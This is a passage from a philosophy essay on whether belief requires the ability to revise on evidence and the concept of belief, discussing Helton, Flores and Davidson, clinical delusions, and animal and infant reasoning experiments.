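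These replies seem right, but another of Helton's replies is harder to combine with her second premise. Some philosophers doubt that rational norms exist, because such norms never seem to guide anyone in forming a belief. Helton answers that a norm is "a measuring tape, not a whip", so we can use it to judge how well someone is doing even if it doesn't guide her. But we can measure things against standards they have no way of meeting, as when we call a stopped clock a bad clock even if nobody can repair it. If the norm of revision is only a measure, Ines's fixation could still be a belief, though a very bad one.

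Helton can infer an ability from the norm only if people are to blame for breaking that norm. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, denies that such a norm applies to every believer. She thinks that animals have beliefs, but that a creature ought to revise its beliefs only if it makes sense to praise or blame it for doing so. Suppose a dog waits at the front door for an owner who came in at the back and is calling from the kitchen. We might say that the dog's belief doesn't fit its evidence, but it would be odd to blame the dog for that. Flores therefore replaces the first premise with a weaker claim, that every belief can be assessed for how well it responds to evidence.

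The weaker claim explains most of the first premise's appeal, but it doesn't imply that the believer can do better. Helton herself allows that it might be rationally better for someone to revise a view they aren't obliged to revise, just as it would be better if you leapt a mile-wide chasm to save a child. An opponent can say the same of Ines's fixation and still call it a belief.

### What a mind can't do and what it won't do

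In support of the second premise, Helton points out that a person who can't read Mandarin has no obligation to correct her beliefs in light of a Mandarin text. But this might be because she doesn't have the evidence, so Helton adds a second case. A woman in the middle of a long proof has all the evidence she needs for the next conclusion, but has reached the limit of what her mind can process. Helton thinks she isn't obliged to draw that conclusion.

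This second case is a problem for the first premise. Suppose the conclusion would refute something the woman already believes. The first premise implies that she ought to give that belief up, since she has strong evidence against it, but the second implies that she has no such obligation, since she can't do it. Both premises can be true only if she never held the belief, and it is hard to accept that the difficulty of a proof could show that she didn't.

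Michael Bishop raised a similar problem in the other commentary. He imagines a sportswriter who holds a mathematical view that her own evidence refutes, but who would need nearly a lifetime to see this. She has just enough time left at thirty-three but not at thirty-four, so on Helton's account her view stops being a belief within that year. Helton accepted that in such cases there may be no fact of the matter about whether someone has a belief.

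A better reply would be to count only evidence that the person can see is relevant to the belief. Then neither woman has such evidence, and both may have beliefs, as long as they would give them up on simpler evidence, such as the word of a mathematician they trust. Ines's fixation still wouldn't count as a belief, because she can see what a bare shelf means.

Sharon Ryan objects to the second premise with a case in which the police have conclusive evidence that a friend stole from you, but you are so fond of her that you can't believe it. Ryan says that you ought to believe it anyway, so "ought" doesn't imply "can". Helton agrees that you ought to, but says that in the relevant sense you also can. Your affection, which is a mental state, stops you, rather than the lack of any mechanism or skill. If you stopped being fond of her, you would change your mind. Similarly, a juror who loathes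 the defendant ought to give up his belief that the man is guilty, even if he can't while the loathing lasts.

Suppose your view that your friend is innocent wouldn't change even if you lost your affection for them and spent years going over the evidence. Helton thinks you would then have no obligation to change it. It follows from her argument that you wouldn't believe your friend is innocent.

### The market on Fridays

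Helton's own example of an unrevisable state is less emotional. Sheryl learns from good evidence that the farmers' market is on Fridays. Later, a small brain lesion leaves her unable to revise this one view but changes nothing else about her mind. The market moves to Sundays. Sheryl sees the flyers, her friends tell her repeatedly, and she walks into the market one Sunday by accident. But every Friday she still turns up at the usual place with her bags and shopping list.

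Sheryl certainly seems to believe that the market is on Fridays. She says so sincerely, acts on it and reasons from it. Helton replies that none of these guarantees belief. A man who is deceiving himself may sincerely say that his husband is faithful while believing that he isn't. Someone pretending to be an elephant lets the pretence guide how she walks. A geometry student can suppose that a triangle has four sides and draw conclusions from that.

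Helton also doesn't think that the three together guarantee belief. Her example is Carolyn, a teenager in the novel *Uncle Vampire*, who has a lasting fantasy that her uncle is a vampire. Carolyn says it sincerely, acts on it and reasons from it. Her uncle has in fact been abusing her, and the fantasy is her way of coping with what she knows. Helton says the fantasy is probably a far-reaching pretence, because it would be strange for one belief to sustain another that conflicts with it.

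Even if that is right about Carolyn, Sheryl is different. Carolyn seems to believe something else about her uncle that explains the fantasy, which is why we doubt that she believes in the vampire. Nothing suggests that Sheryl believes, deep down, that the market is on Sundays. She isn't coping with anything, and she didn't adopt her view for the sake of argument, as people adopt suppositions. It is hard to see what her state could be other than a belief, unless we invent a new kind of state for cases like hers.

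Bishop also raised the case of a gambler who bets on two claims he believes and on a third that he sees follows from them. The third is so complicated that he can keep it in mind but can't revise it. Helton said that the gambler doesn't believe the third claim but accepts it, and that acceptance explains all three bets. Bishop then asked what is left for belief to explain. Helton agreed that beliefs guide action only because they are a kind of acceptance, and said that belief explains why an acceptance changes when the evidence does. On this view, Ines walks past the dairy shelves because she accepts that there is milk at home, and whether she also believes it matters only when we ask what would change her mind. The position is consistent, but it means that belief no longer explains much of what people ordinarily use it to explain.

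### What the word "belief" is for

Flores reaches nearly the same requirement without using "ought". She borrows a method from Edward Craig, who asked what people need the concept of knowledge for. Craig answered that they need it to pick out good informants, and he worked out from this what the concept should apply to. Flores asks the same about belief, and answers that one of the concept's main uses is to identify whom we can engage with by offering evidence on a given question. For example, if Tom believes that the bakery closes at five, Ines can show him the sign on the door, but the sign is irrelevant if he is only imagining that it does.

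Flores holds that for the concept of belief to serve this purpose, belief must require a capacity to respond rationally to evidence. Distraction, wishful thinking or social pressure can mask this capacity, so a believer may be very hard to persuade. A stricter requirement, that a belief change whenever anyone offers good evidence, would exclude many ordinary beliefs. But if it only had to be possible for the state to change, a state that could change only through some freak accident would count, and calling it a belief would give other people no useful information.

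Flores illustrates the difference between believing and imagining with someone who is marking papers at home while imagining a holiday in the tropics. She has sensory evidence that she is at home, and she believes it, but she goes on imagining the holiday. Since her beliefs respond to the evidence, nothing is masking her response to it, and the imagining continues because it isn't sensitive to that evidence.

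The capacity to change a belief on evidence doesn't require language or reflection. A creature can revise a belief as the evidence supports without being aware of it, and it needs language only for evidence that comes in words. Flores thinks that bees probably have the capacity, since they seem to keep mental maps of their surroundings and update them when another bee's dance shows where to find pollen. She excludes caterpillars that climb towards light even when this starves them. She also excludes states that change only through association, since these need repeated experiences to change, whereas one piece of evidence can be enough to end a belief. The line between association and responding to evidence may be hard to draw, however. In the discussion of Helton's earlier paper, one commenter pointed out that a sophisticated enough associative system can produce rational thought.

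One objection to Flores's starting point is that we use the concept of belief mainly to explain and predict what people do. She replies that desires also explain and predict behaviour, so this can't be what sets beliefs apart. But beliefs and desires explain behaviour differently. Sheryl's shopping trips make sense if she wants vegetables and believes the market is on Fridays, and the explanation works just as well if nothing can change her mind about the day.

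A concept can also apply to things that don't serve its purpose. People have the concept of a chair because they need to pick out things to sit on, but a chair that would collapse under anyone is still a chair. Flores recognizes that her method might show only that typical beliefs are open to evidence. She says she is open to this weaker conclusion, but she prefers the strict requirement because it gives psychologists a clear category to study. That is a reason to adopt a definition, but it doesn't show that Sheryl has no belief in the ordinary sense.

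### People who say that they are dead

Sheryl is imaginary, but some patients resemble her. People with Cotard delusion say they are dead, and people with Capgras delusion say an impostor has replaced someone close to them, such as a spouse. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that aren't amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence. If that means patients can't change them, either the revision requirement is false or delusions aren't beliefs.

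There are good reasons to call delusions beliefs. Some patients act on them. In a review of 260 people with Capgras delusion, 18 per cent had attacked the supposed impostor. Patients also reason from their delusions. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, mention a man with Cotard delusion who believed he was dead, noticed the heat while visiting South Africa, and concluded that he must be in hell.

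Flores (2021), in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*, argues that delusions can be beliefs even if a believer must be able to change its mind on evidence, because patients have the capacity to respond to evidence and something masks it. She bases this partly on how patients behave when they hear the evidence. Doctors asked J.K., a woman who said she was dead, whether she could feel her heart beating. She said she could, and concluded that a heartbeat couldn't be evidence that she was alive. She agreed that the doctors wouldn't feel their own hearts beat if they were dead. Another patient, who claimed to have two families, said he would find his own story very hard to believe if he heard it from someone else.

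These patients understand what the evidence would normally show. Flores takes this as a sign that they could respond to it properly, but it is a weak one. Someone can know what would persuade a reasonable person yet be unable to be persuaded by it, and Sheryl might well know this about the flyers.

Flores also points out that patients often avoid evidence against their delusions. Robert Chapman, who recovered from delusions of grandeur and persecution, wrote that he had been afraid to check his ideas against reality in case they collapsed. He would have had nothing to fear from evidence that couldn't change his mind. But people can avoid evidence for other reasons. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang said that while she had Cotard delusion, she kept away from proof that she was alive because it pointed to her insanity. And Chapman's fear shows only that he expected evidence to have some effect on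 him, and that effect might have been weaker than it should have been.

Better evidence comes from patients who change their minds. A woman called LU also said that she was dead. When asked how she had known that her grandmother was dead, LU said that her grandmother had had her eyes closed and hadn't moved. LU admitted that she herself was moving and talking, and became less sure that she was dead. Within a week the delusion seemed to have gone. It might have been about to go anyway, but she began to doubt it during the conversation.

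Cognitive behavioural therapy is a talking treatment in which patients, among other things, examine the evidence for and against what they think. Flores says it has a relatively high success rate with delusions, and regards this as the most decisive sign that many patients can respond to evidence. But the success rate alone can't show this, because patients may have improved for other reasons, such as the company and attention they get in therapy or medication they take at the same time. A comparison with equally long sessions in which nobody discussed the evidence would be more informative. If patients did much better when the evidence was discussed, many of them must have been able to respond to it.

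### Patients who never improve

Even excellent results from therapy wouldn't show whether the patients it didn't help have a masked capacity to respond to evidence or no such capacity. Suppose a man has said for twenty years that an impostor has replaced his wife, and nothing anyone shows him has made a difference. Perhaps he could respond to the evidence but something always interferes, or perhaps, like Sheryl, he can't respond to it at all.

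The requirement is about this very belief, so he doesn't meet it by changing his mind about the weather or the football results. Sheryl does that too. Recovering in the end doesn't prove that he had the capacity all along, either. Flores thinks it unlikely that patients lose the capacity when a delusion begins and get it back when it goes. That is surely right for someone like LU, who recovered within days of a conversation. But a man whose delusion began with a head injury and lifted only as his brain healed may have lost the capacity and regained it.

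A more useful test is to identify something that might be masking the capacity, remove it, and present the evidence again. Flores suggests several possible masks. Many patients have strange experiences that seem to confirm the delusion. Some want to keep it, because it is pleasant or because giving it up would mean admitting that something has gone badly wrong. Many have trouble overriding their first impressions, and Flores cites a finding that patients who get better at this have an easier time abandoning their delusions. If the man's wife felt familiar to him again and he then responded to the evidence, his capacity had been masked. If every plausible mask were removed and he still didn't waver, we could reasonably conclude that he lacked the capacity.

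Small changes in confidence could also show that someone is able to respond to evidence. Flores describes a study of people with schizophrenia, whose confidence in their delusions rose and fell even within a single day and tended to be lower when they had been with other people. Nobody checked whether this was because those people gave them counter-evidence. If someone's confidence dropped whenever he heard good evidence against his delusion and then climbed back, he would have this ability even if he never gave up the delusion.

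Some patients probably lack the capacity to change their minds on evidence. Flores says that people usually get over their delusions, except when the delusions come from a degenerative brain disease. The disease might destroy whatever the capacity depends on, as the surgeon did with Numan's reasoning. Then two men might say the same things about their wives, get just as angry and lock the same doors, but only the one who still had the capacity would believe that his wife was an impostor. Flores accepts that there can be a hidden fact of this kind, which psychologists would have to discover.

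The requirement can also become too easy to meet. Helton says that a state counts as revisable even if it changes very slowly, after long exposure to the evidence. So twenty years without improvement doesn't prove that the man can't change his mind. As with any claim about masking, anyone who says that he has the capacity should say beforehand what conditions would lead him to use it.

### Belief without any minimum of rationality

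Smithies and colleagues reject the idea that believers must meet any minimum standard of rationality. They argue mainly against Lewis, who thought that the word "belief" gets its meaning from the everyday psychology we use to explain one another's behaviour. Part of that psychology is the assumption that people are at least a little rational, so Lewis concluded that anyone who has beliefs must be too.

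Smithies and colleagues don't think that delusions refute him. Lisa Bortolotti had argued that delusions show that belief needs no such minimum, but also that they are only more extreme versions of superstition, prejudice and self-deception. Smithies and colleagues reply that if a standard is low enough for those to meet, delusions probably meet it too. Nor do they think he is refuted by experiments on reasoning such as Wason's, which show that people make systematic mistakes but also that they often get things right.

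Smithies and colleagues begin their own argument with real patients, who differ in how far a delusion affects what they do and infer, but who all express a feeling of conviction. They then move by small steps to imaginary beings whose states still come with that feeling but don't function rationally at all. They see no principled point along the way where belief stops.

The small steps alone can't prove that the states at the far end are beliefs, since day also turns into night gradually and the two are still different. The feeling of conviction has to be what makes those states beliefs. But Ines feels no conviction about the milk while she is asleep, so being ready to feel it would have to be enough. It is also doubtful that a being who felt sure there was milk, but never acted on it, reasoned from it or expected to see any, would believe there was milk. Flores says that her account excludes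 such states, which seems acceptable.

Being rational enough, as Lewis requires, is different from being able to revise one's beliefs, as Helton requires. Someone who could follow the evidence but almost never did might fall below Lewis's minimum yet meet the revision requirement for all her beliefs. Sheryl easily meets Lewis's minimum because she is sensible about everything except the market, but she fails the revision requirement for her view of the market. So an argument against Lewis doesn't necessarily count against Helton.

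Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini defends a weaker constraint than Helton's. She holds that beliefs necessarily keep at least a minimal level of rationality. J.K. might meet such a standard, because she tried to reconcile her heartbeat with being dead. Whether Sheryl meets it may depend on how she responds to the flyers. If she says that the printer must have made a mistake, she resembles an ordinary stubborn believer. If she reads them, agrees that they are accurate and sets off on Friday anyway, it is less clear what she believes. Helton doesn't say how Sheryl responds, which may be one reason people disagree about the case.

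The arguments for a strict revision requirement therefore do not show that Sheryl has no belief. They better support the claims that beliefs normally respond to evidence and that a state that could never do so would be at best a defective belief.

### Is changing one's mind a kind of reasoning?

When Numan sees the bare shelf and stops believing that there is milk, she might seem to be reasoning. If she is, anyone who accepts the revision requirement has to say that belief requires reasoning.

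Neither Helton nor Flores thinks the change has to involve an inference. Helton says it may happen involuntarily and outside awareness. But it has to come about in the right way. Suppose you believe there are no aliens, and read in a reliable newspaper that the government has caught one. You are so shocked that you fall off your chair, and the blow to your head wipes out your belief. The evidence caused the change, but you didn't respond rationally to it. Flores requires a capacity whose function is to bring beliefs into line with evidence, which seems enough to exclude such accidents.

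When Numan sees that there is no milk, her new belief replaces the old one. She needn't be reasoning by Boghossian's standard, any more than when she fetches the milk. She may not be reasoning by Broome's standard either, since a simple replacement needn't involve a move that could seem right to her. Kornblith's looser standard requires only that mental states interact because of what they represent, so more or less anything that meets the revision requirement reasons a little by that standard.

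Some evidence calls for reasoning in the stricter sense. Suppose Tom mentions that he made a huge rice pudding last night and had to borrow milk from the neighbours to finish it. Ines concludes that the carton at home must be empty. Numan understands what Tom said but can't put it together with what she remembers, so she still believes that there is milk. If a believer had to be able to respond to all the evidence against her belief, Numan would fail the requirement, but so would the woman who couldn't finish her proof and, ultimately, everyone else. If the requirement covers only evidence whose relevance the believer can see, Numan can meet it without responding to Tom's story, because she would change her mind if she saw the shelf.

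So on a demanding definition of reasoning, belief can require the ability to revise on evidence without requiring reasoning. A bee that updates its map after another bee's dance could meet that requirement without drawing a conclusion in Boghossian's sense.

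## Whether a believer must understand that beliefs can be false

When Numan sees the bare shelf, she stops believing that there is milk, but she may never think "I was wrong about the milk." Ines probably would. According to the reflection requirement, someone who could never think anything of that kind has no beliefs. The best-known defence of this requirement is Davidson's *Rational Animals*, which develops ideas from his earlier essay *Thought and Talk* (1975). Davidson also argues that only a creature with a language can understand that a belief may be mistaken. If he is right, dogs and young babies have no beliefs, however sensibly they behave.

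He says that a creature must have a language before it can have any thoughts, and he counts beliefs, desires and intentions as thoughts. He does not say that people are aware of everything they believe, or that they can't think what they can't put into words.

### A dog barking up the wrong tree

Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, puts its paws on the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost surely be right. Davidson (1975) tells the story with a squirrel and admits that it isn't hard to credit the dog with such a belief. In a later essay, he explains why we should hesitate to do so.

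Suppose the oak is the oldest tree nearby. If Ines is watching from the window and believes that the cat is up the oak, we can ask whether she also believes that it is up the oldest tree nearby. She may well not, because she can believe that the cat is up the oak without knowing how old the tree is. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the same question about the dog.

The word "tree" is a problem too. Someone who believes that a cat is up a tree has many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Davidson thinks that without many beliefs like these, there would be no reason to say that a belief was about a tree, though he doesn't think there is a fixed list. Whichever belief we first attribute to the dog, we soon reach others that we have no idea how to check for. He concludes that crediting a creature with even one belief requires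 a very complex pattern of behaviour, which he thinks only creatures with a language show.

Davidson argues that a belief's identity depends partly on its logical relations to other beliefs. He concludes that nobody's beliefs can be thoroughly incoherent, and that anyone with a single belief must have a largely correct logic. This may not require believers to reason. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, distinguishes thinking and acting reasonably from being able to reflect on one's reasons. Beliefs could be coherent without their owner having reasoned to make them so, as many would be if people store them like maps.

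Davidson thinks the argument from the web of beliefs shows only that there probably can't be much thought without language, and even that may be too strong. When the dog barks up the oak, runs round the trunk and settles down to wait, we can explain this equally well by saying that it thinks the cat is up the oak or that it thinks a furry animal is up that tree, but not by saying that it thinks the cat has turned into an acorn. Ludwig suggests describing the dog's belief by the whole class of sentences that work equally well, since any one of them credits the dog with concepts that are too sophisticated. He compares this to measuring temperature, since the water in a kettle has a definite temperature whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit.

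Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, also finds a gap in the logic. Even if both beliefs and sentences have definite contents, it doesn't follow that beliefs need sentences, because other things might have definite contents too. If Fodor is right that thinking uses an inner language, an animal could have such a language without being able to speak or understand a public one.

Even if talking about an animal's beliefs helps us explain what it does, that doesn't show that it has any. Davidson imagines someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The explanation may be the best this person has, but it is wrong, because the desire belongs to the people who built the missile. Davidson accepts that animals behave in far more varied ways than missiles, and that we often have no better way to explain what they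 do. So he needs to identify something that belief requires and only language can supply.

### The coin in the pocket

His main argument has three steps.

1. Anyone who has beliefs has the concept of belief.
2. Anyone who has the concept of belief understands the difference between what someone takes to be true and what is true.
3. Only someone who communicates in a language can understand that difference.

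Davidson supports the first step with an example of surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and are surprised to find no coin. Surprise, unlike being startled, requires beliefs, and Davidson says it takes more than having a belief and then losing it. You also have to notice the contrast between your earlier belief and your present one, which means coming to believe that the earlier one was false. This is a belief about a belief, so you need the concept of belief to have it. He then claims that nobody could have the stock of beliefs that any believer needs without being open to surprises like this.

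Having an expectation fail falls between being startled and judging that one was wrong. If a pan crashes to the floor in a quiet kitchen, Ines jumps, though she wasn't expecting anything in particular. If she picks up a nearly empty carton that she takes to be full, her arm flies up because she had prepared to lift a litre of milk. A moment later she may think, "I thought this was full." Her arm's movement depends on an expectation about the carton, while the later thought is about her own belief.

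Davidson's argument needs one kind of surprise that both comes with having beliefs and requires the concept of belief. Anyone with beliefs can plausibly have expectations that turn out wrong, as Ines's did when she lifted the carton, but her arm's movement doesn't clearly require the concept of belief. Her later thought, "I thought this was full", plausibly does require it, but it isn't clear that everyone with beliefs can have such thoughts.

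Davidson discusses a harder example from Donald Weiss. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone, with no language. One day he heats a piece of metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and succeeds. Davidson says that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect on them. Since Arthur has no language, Davidson has to deny that Arthur is surprised. This denial would be easier to accept if he had already shown that surprise requires language, but he is using surprise to argue for that.

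Babies seem to be surprised too. In experiments Karen Wynn reported in 1992, babies as young as five months saw a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. When the screen came down, they looked longer at one toy than at two. Roskies concludes that babies can be surprised more than a year before they can speak. She adds that other primates, which never learn to speak, also look longer when something violates their expectations.

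A defender of Davidson could say that the babies merely register a mismatch, as Ines's arm does. Roskies replies that a baby who trusts what she sees over what she had pictured has some grasp of the difference between how things are and how she took them to be. This reply seems to credit the baby with too much. When a car enters a tunnel, its satnav estimates the car's position from its speed, and when the signal returns, the satnav replaces the estimate with the measured position. It does this without any concept of a real world that its estimates might fail to match. Babies are far more sophisticated than satnavs, but comparing a prediction with an observation and keeping the observation isn't enough to show that they have this concept.

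So looking times don't prove that babies have the concept of belief, even in a weak sense. But this doesn't help Davidson, because he needed to show that every believer has the concept. If babies can expect two toys and correct themselves when they see only one, it isn't clear why they must also think about their own expectations to count as believing anything.

Ludwig has two other objections to the argument from surprise. An all-knowing being would have no false beliefs, so it could never be surprised in Davidson's sense, but it would be strange to conclude that such a being had no beliefs. A child could also presumably learn to talk before she could recognise that she had held a false belief, whether or not real children do.

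Ludwig nevertheless offers another defense of the first step. He argues that believers act, so they must have beliefs about which actions lead to which results, and for that they need the concept of an action. He thinks nobody can have this concept without the concepts of belief, desire and intention. But a dog might expect the gate to open when it pushes with its nose. The dog would need some way to represent the push, though it doesn't seem to need the idea that pushing, unlike sneezing, is something one does for a reason.

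### What having the concept of belief could mean

Roskies thinks Davidson's argument sounds convincing because "having the concept of belief" can mean several things. On the most demanding reading, someone has the concept only if they can pass a false-belief test. In the usual version, a child watches a puppet put chocolate in a drawer and leave. While the puppet is away, someone moves the chocolate to a cupboard, and the child has to say where the puppet will look when it comes back. Many children under four say the cupboard.

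Roskies points out that children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed." If they can't pass the test because they lack the concept, then the first step of Davidson's argument is false, since these children obviously have beliefs. Some psychologists think the usual test is just too hard, because children have to talk and resist the urge to name the chocolate's real location. In a version without words, fifteen-month-olds looked longer when someone who hadn't seen an object being moved searched for it in its new place. If these babies understand false beliefs, the argument fails at the third step instead, since they can hardly speak. Later attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results, but Roskies's objection works whichever psychologists are right.

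A less demanding reading requires only the ability to recognise that others have mental states. Roskies cites an experiment in which low-ranking chimpanzees (she calls them rhesus monkeys) went for food only when a dominant male couldn't see it. They seem to have taken account of what he could see, even though they have no language. It is less clear whether any animal can also attribute beliefs to others, and Roskies accepts that this might need language or at least some use of symbols. But she finds no good argument that a creature has to attribute beliefs to others before it can have beliefs itself.

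| Meaning of "having the concept of belief" | Must every believer have it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that people can act on false beliefs | No, if two-year-olds lack it | No, if fifteen-month-olds have it |
| Recognising mental states in others | No good argument that they must | Not for recognising what others can see; unclear for beliefs |
| Distinguishing how things are from how one takes them to be | More plausible | No, according to Roskies |

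If the first step uses an undemanding reading and the third uses a demanding one, both steps may look true, but then the conclusion doesn't follow. Roskies thinks this shift explains much of the argument's appeal.

Even the second step is open to question. In *Awareness of Belief*, Butterfill asks whether someone could be aware that people have different beliefs without understanding that any of them is false. Suppose a small boy thinks it isn't raining and knows that Molly thinks it is. He might expect her to take an umbrella without realising that one of them must be wrong. Davidson would say he can't really be aware of her belief unless he realises this. But he would at least have something that helps him predict what she does, and it isn't obvious that he needs more than that to believe it isn't raining.

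To have a belief about one's beliefs, one needs a belief for it to be about. Roskies takes this as a sign that having beliefs comes before reflecting on them. Davidson can answer that the two arrive together, since he thinks beliefs come only in large sets. That is possible, but it makes learning hard to explain, because nothing a child picked up before she had the concept of belief would count as a belief, including whatever she used to learn what words mean.

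### Learning about mistakes from other people

The third step is that understanding the difference between true and false requires language. To explain why, Davidson imagines being bolted to the ground. He could tell what direction things were in but often not how far away they were, because he couldn't move to a second position. He thinks that the idea of an objective world also requires a second position, and that another person provides it. When two people talk about something they can both see, each can compare what the other says with the thing itself. Davidson calls this triangulation.

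In the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, Murphy describes monkeys that scream when they see a lion and learn to climb a tree when they hear another monkey scream. In poor evening light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. A second monkey sees both the lion and the wrong reaction, so it witnesses a mistake. A monkey living alone would also make mistakes, and might suffer for them, but on Davidson's view it could never realise that it had made one.

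The example suggests how living with others might help a creature grasp the idea of a mistake, but these monkeys only scream and climb trees. If they can learn about mistakes this way, they don't need language in Davidson's sense, which involves interpreting what others say. Roskies likewise sees no reason why triangulation should require speech rather than some other way of acting together. She also doubts that triangulation could produce the idea of an objective world, since to triangulate, a creature must already see the other creature as part of the world outside its own mind.

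The idea of a mistake is also useful to someone who is alone. Ludwig mentions correcting one's own earlier beliefs in the light of new evidence. A castaway who had never met anyone might bury some roots, dig in the wrong place the next day, and then find them two trees further along. Thinking that she had remembered wrongly would help her, because she might then mark the spot next time. Ludwig's other example is explaining why a dog barks up the wrong tree, which we can do without interpreting any speech.

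Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to show that talking with others is the only way to get the idea of objective truth. He says only that he has no idea how else anyone could get it. Since he doesn't prove the third step and the first is doubtful, the argument gives us little reason to reject Flores's view that animals have beliefs.

### From the hunting dog to the two cups

Even if animals have beliefs, they might not be able to reason from them. In an old story about the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a hunting dog reaches a point where its quarry could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs the first two, finds no scent, and sets off down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that the quarry took one of the three roads, but not the first or second, so it must have taken the third. The story was awkward for the Stoics because, as Ludwig notes, they thought that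 animals without language couldn't reason or have beliefs.

Psychologists test a simpler version of this inference, with two possibilities instead of three. In 2004, Josep Call reported an experiment with 30 apes (12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos). He hid food in one of two cups. On some trials he showed the ape that one cup was empty, or shook the empty cup, which made no sound. As a group, the apes then tended to choose the other cup, although they had neither seen nor heard the food in it. Other tests suggested that they weren't just drawn to noisy cups or put off by silent ones, and Call concluded that they understood that the food caused the noise when a cup was shaken.

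But an ape can choose the full cup without reasoning about it. If it avoids the cup it knows is empty, only the other is left. Or it might start with two separate thoughts, "maybe here" and "maybe there", and drop the first when it sees that the first cup is empty. It would then try the second cup because the food might still be there, without having concluded that it must be. The hunting dog might do the same with the last road.

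### Why four cups are better

In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey published a test that helps tell these possibilities apart. They used two pairs of cups, A and B, and C and D. They hid one sticker in each pair without letting the child see which cup it went into, then showed the child that one cup, say B, was empty. The child could choose one cup and keep whatever was inside.

One sticker is in A or B, and B is empty, so it must be in A. The other sticker is equally likely to be in C or D. A child who merely avoids the empty cup has no reason to prefer A to C or D.

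| How the child chooses | Chooses A | Finds a sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids B and picks any other cup at random | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Works out that A must contain a sticker | Always | Always |

A child who only avoids the empty cup still wins a sticker two times in three, so the test measures how often the child chooses A. Mody and Carey found that children aged three to five chose it more often than avoiding the empty cup would predict, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not. In the same study, children of 23 months did well with two cups. So a child can pass the two-cup test without being able to pass the four-cup test, and it would be rash to conclude from Call's results alone that apes make the full inference.

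In a study published in 2019, Irene Pepperberg and colleagues, including Mody and Carey, gave the four-cup test to a grey parrot called Griffin, who passed and did better than the five-year-olds. The researchers ran control trials and concluded that he hadn't passed by learning a trick, such as choosing whichever cup was next to the empty one. Griffin is only one bird, and unusual in having learned to use some English words for things like colours and shapes. That isn't language in Davidson's sense, but the training may have helped. In 2021, Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon reported that baboons could also solve a similar task.

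Babies may be able to rule out alternatives earlier than the cup tests suggest. Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) showed 12- and 19-month-olds scenes with two different objects whose top halves looked the same. One object ended up in a cup with only its top showing, so the babies could identify it only by seeing that the other was still behind a screen. They looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the wrong object. Their pupils also widened at the moment they could have made the inference. But looking longer at an odd result is easier than using a conclusion to choose a cup, which may be why older children still struggle with the four-cup test.

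### Is excluding a cup reasoning?

An animal could pass the four-cup test without using anything like the words "or" and "not". Suppose Griffin keeps track of how likely each cup is to hold a treat. At first the chance is one half for all four. When he sees that B is empty, its chance drops to zero, and A's rises to one because one of those two cups must hold a treat. C and D stay at one half, so he chooses A. Michael Rescorla has suggested a similar explanation for Chrysippus's dog, in which the dog adjusts the probability it assigns to each route.

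Whether adjusting these chances is reasoning depends on the standard. By Kornblith's standard it is, because Griffin's mental states interact in a way that depends on what they represent. By Boghossian's, it is reasoning only if Griffin takes the fact that B is empty to support the claim that there is a treat in A, and the test doesn't show that he does. Broome's account is again between these two. It requires that Griffin's choice of A seem right to him, in the sense that he would correct it if something were wrong with it.

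We could test for this by taking away his reason for choosing A. Suppose Griffin sees that B is empty, then learns that someone took a treat out of that pair of cups earlier. If he chose A because the treat had to be somewhere in the pair, he should now lose interest in A. If he had merely learned to go for the cup beside the empty one, he would still choose A.

A 2025 study by Hanna Schleihauf, Emily Sanford and colleagues comes close to this. Chimpanzees got a clue about which of two boxes held food, chose one, and then got a clue pointing to the other box. They tended to switch if the second clue was stronger than the first, and to stay with their choice if it was weaker. In a further experiment, the chimpanzees took into account evidence that an earlier clue was misleading. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. The behaviour doesn't require that explanation,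 because an animal could trust a clue less without thinking about its own beliefs. But the result is good evidence for reasoning in Broome's sense.

### Reasoning, believing, or neither

So an animal that finds the food may reason without language, may have beliefs without reasoning from them, or may do neither.

The best evidence for reasoning without language is the baboons' success with the harder task and the chimpanzees' handling of misleading clues. Griffin's success is also evidence, subject to the reservation about his training. If these animals reason, they have beliefs to reason from, and Davidson's conclusion is false. But the cup tests don't show whether an animal understands that beliefs can be mistaken. Griffin need not think the treat is in B before he finds that B is empty, so he can rule B out without having been wrong about it. The chimpanzees that switch boxes had presumably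 been inclined to believe something they then gave up, which is closer to what Davidson asked for, but they could give it up without judging that they had been wrong.

An animal that passes only the two-cup test might have beliefs without reasoning. It could remember that one cup was empty, want food, and go to the other cup. Whether that is a small piece of reasoning is the same question as whether Numan reasons when she fetches the milk. The question also arises for Malcolm's dog, because what it saw of the chase seems to guide it to the oak, though nothing in the story requires it to draw a conclusion.

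Someone who thinks that these animals neither reason nor believe can treat them like the missile and say that we talk about their beliefs only because we lack a better explanation. No cup test could rule this out completely. But we can explain the missile's flight better by referring to its designers, and as results like those with the misleading clues accumulate, it becomes harder to say what would better explain the chimpanzees' behavior.

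Failing a test doesn't show that a creature can't reason. The two-and-a-half-year-olds who failed with four cups could already talk, and children of that age tell their parents where they think the ball is. They have beliefs and probably draw some conclusions from them, even if they can't yet work out that there must be a sticker in cup A.

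## How a system that does not reason can be wrong or misled

If Tom drinks the last of the milk and puts the empty carton back, Ines may look in the fridge and believe there is milk. She is mistaken, though her eyes and brain are working properly. A heater that stays on in a warm room has also gone wrong, but it is less clear that anything is mistaken. A part may have jammed, or every part may be working and the heat is on because the thermostat hangs in a cold draught.

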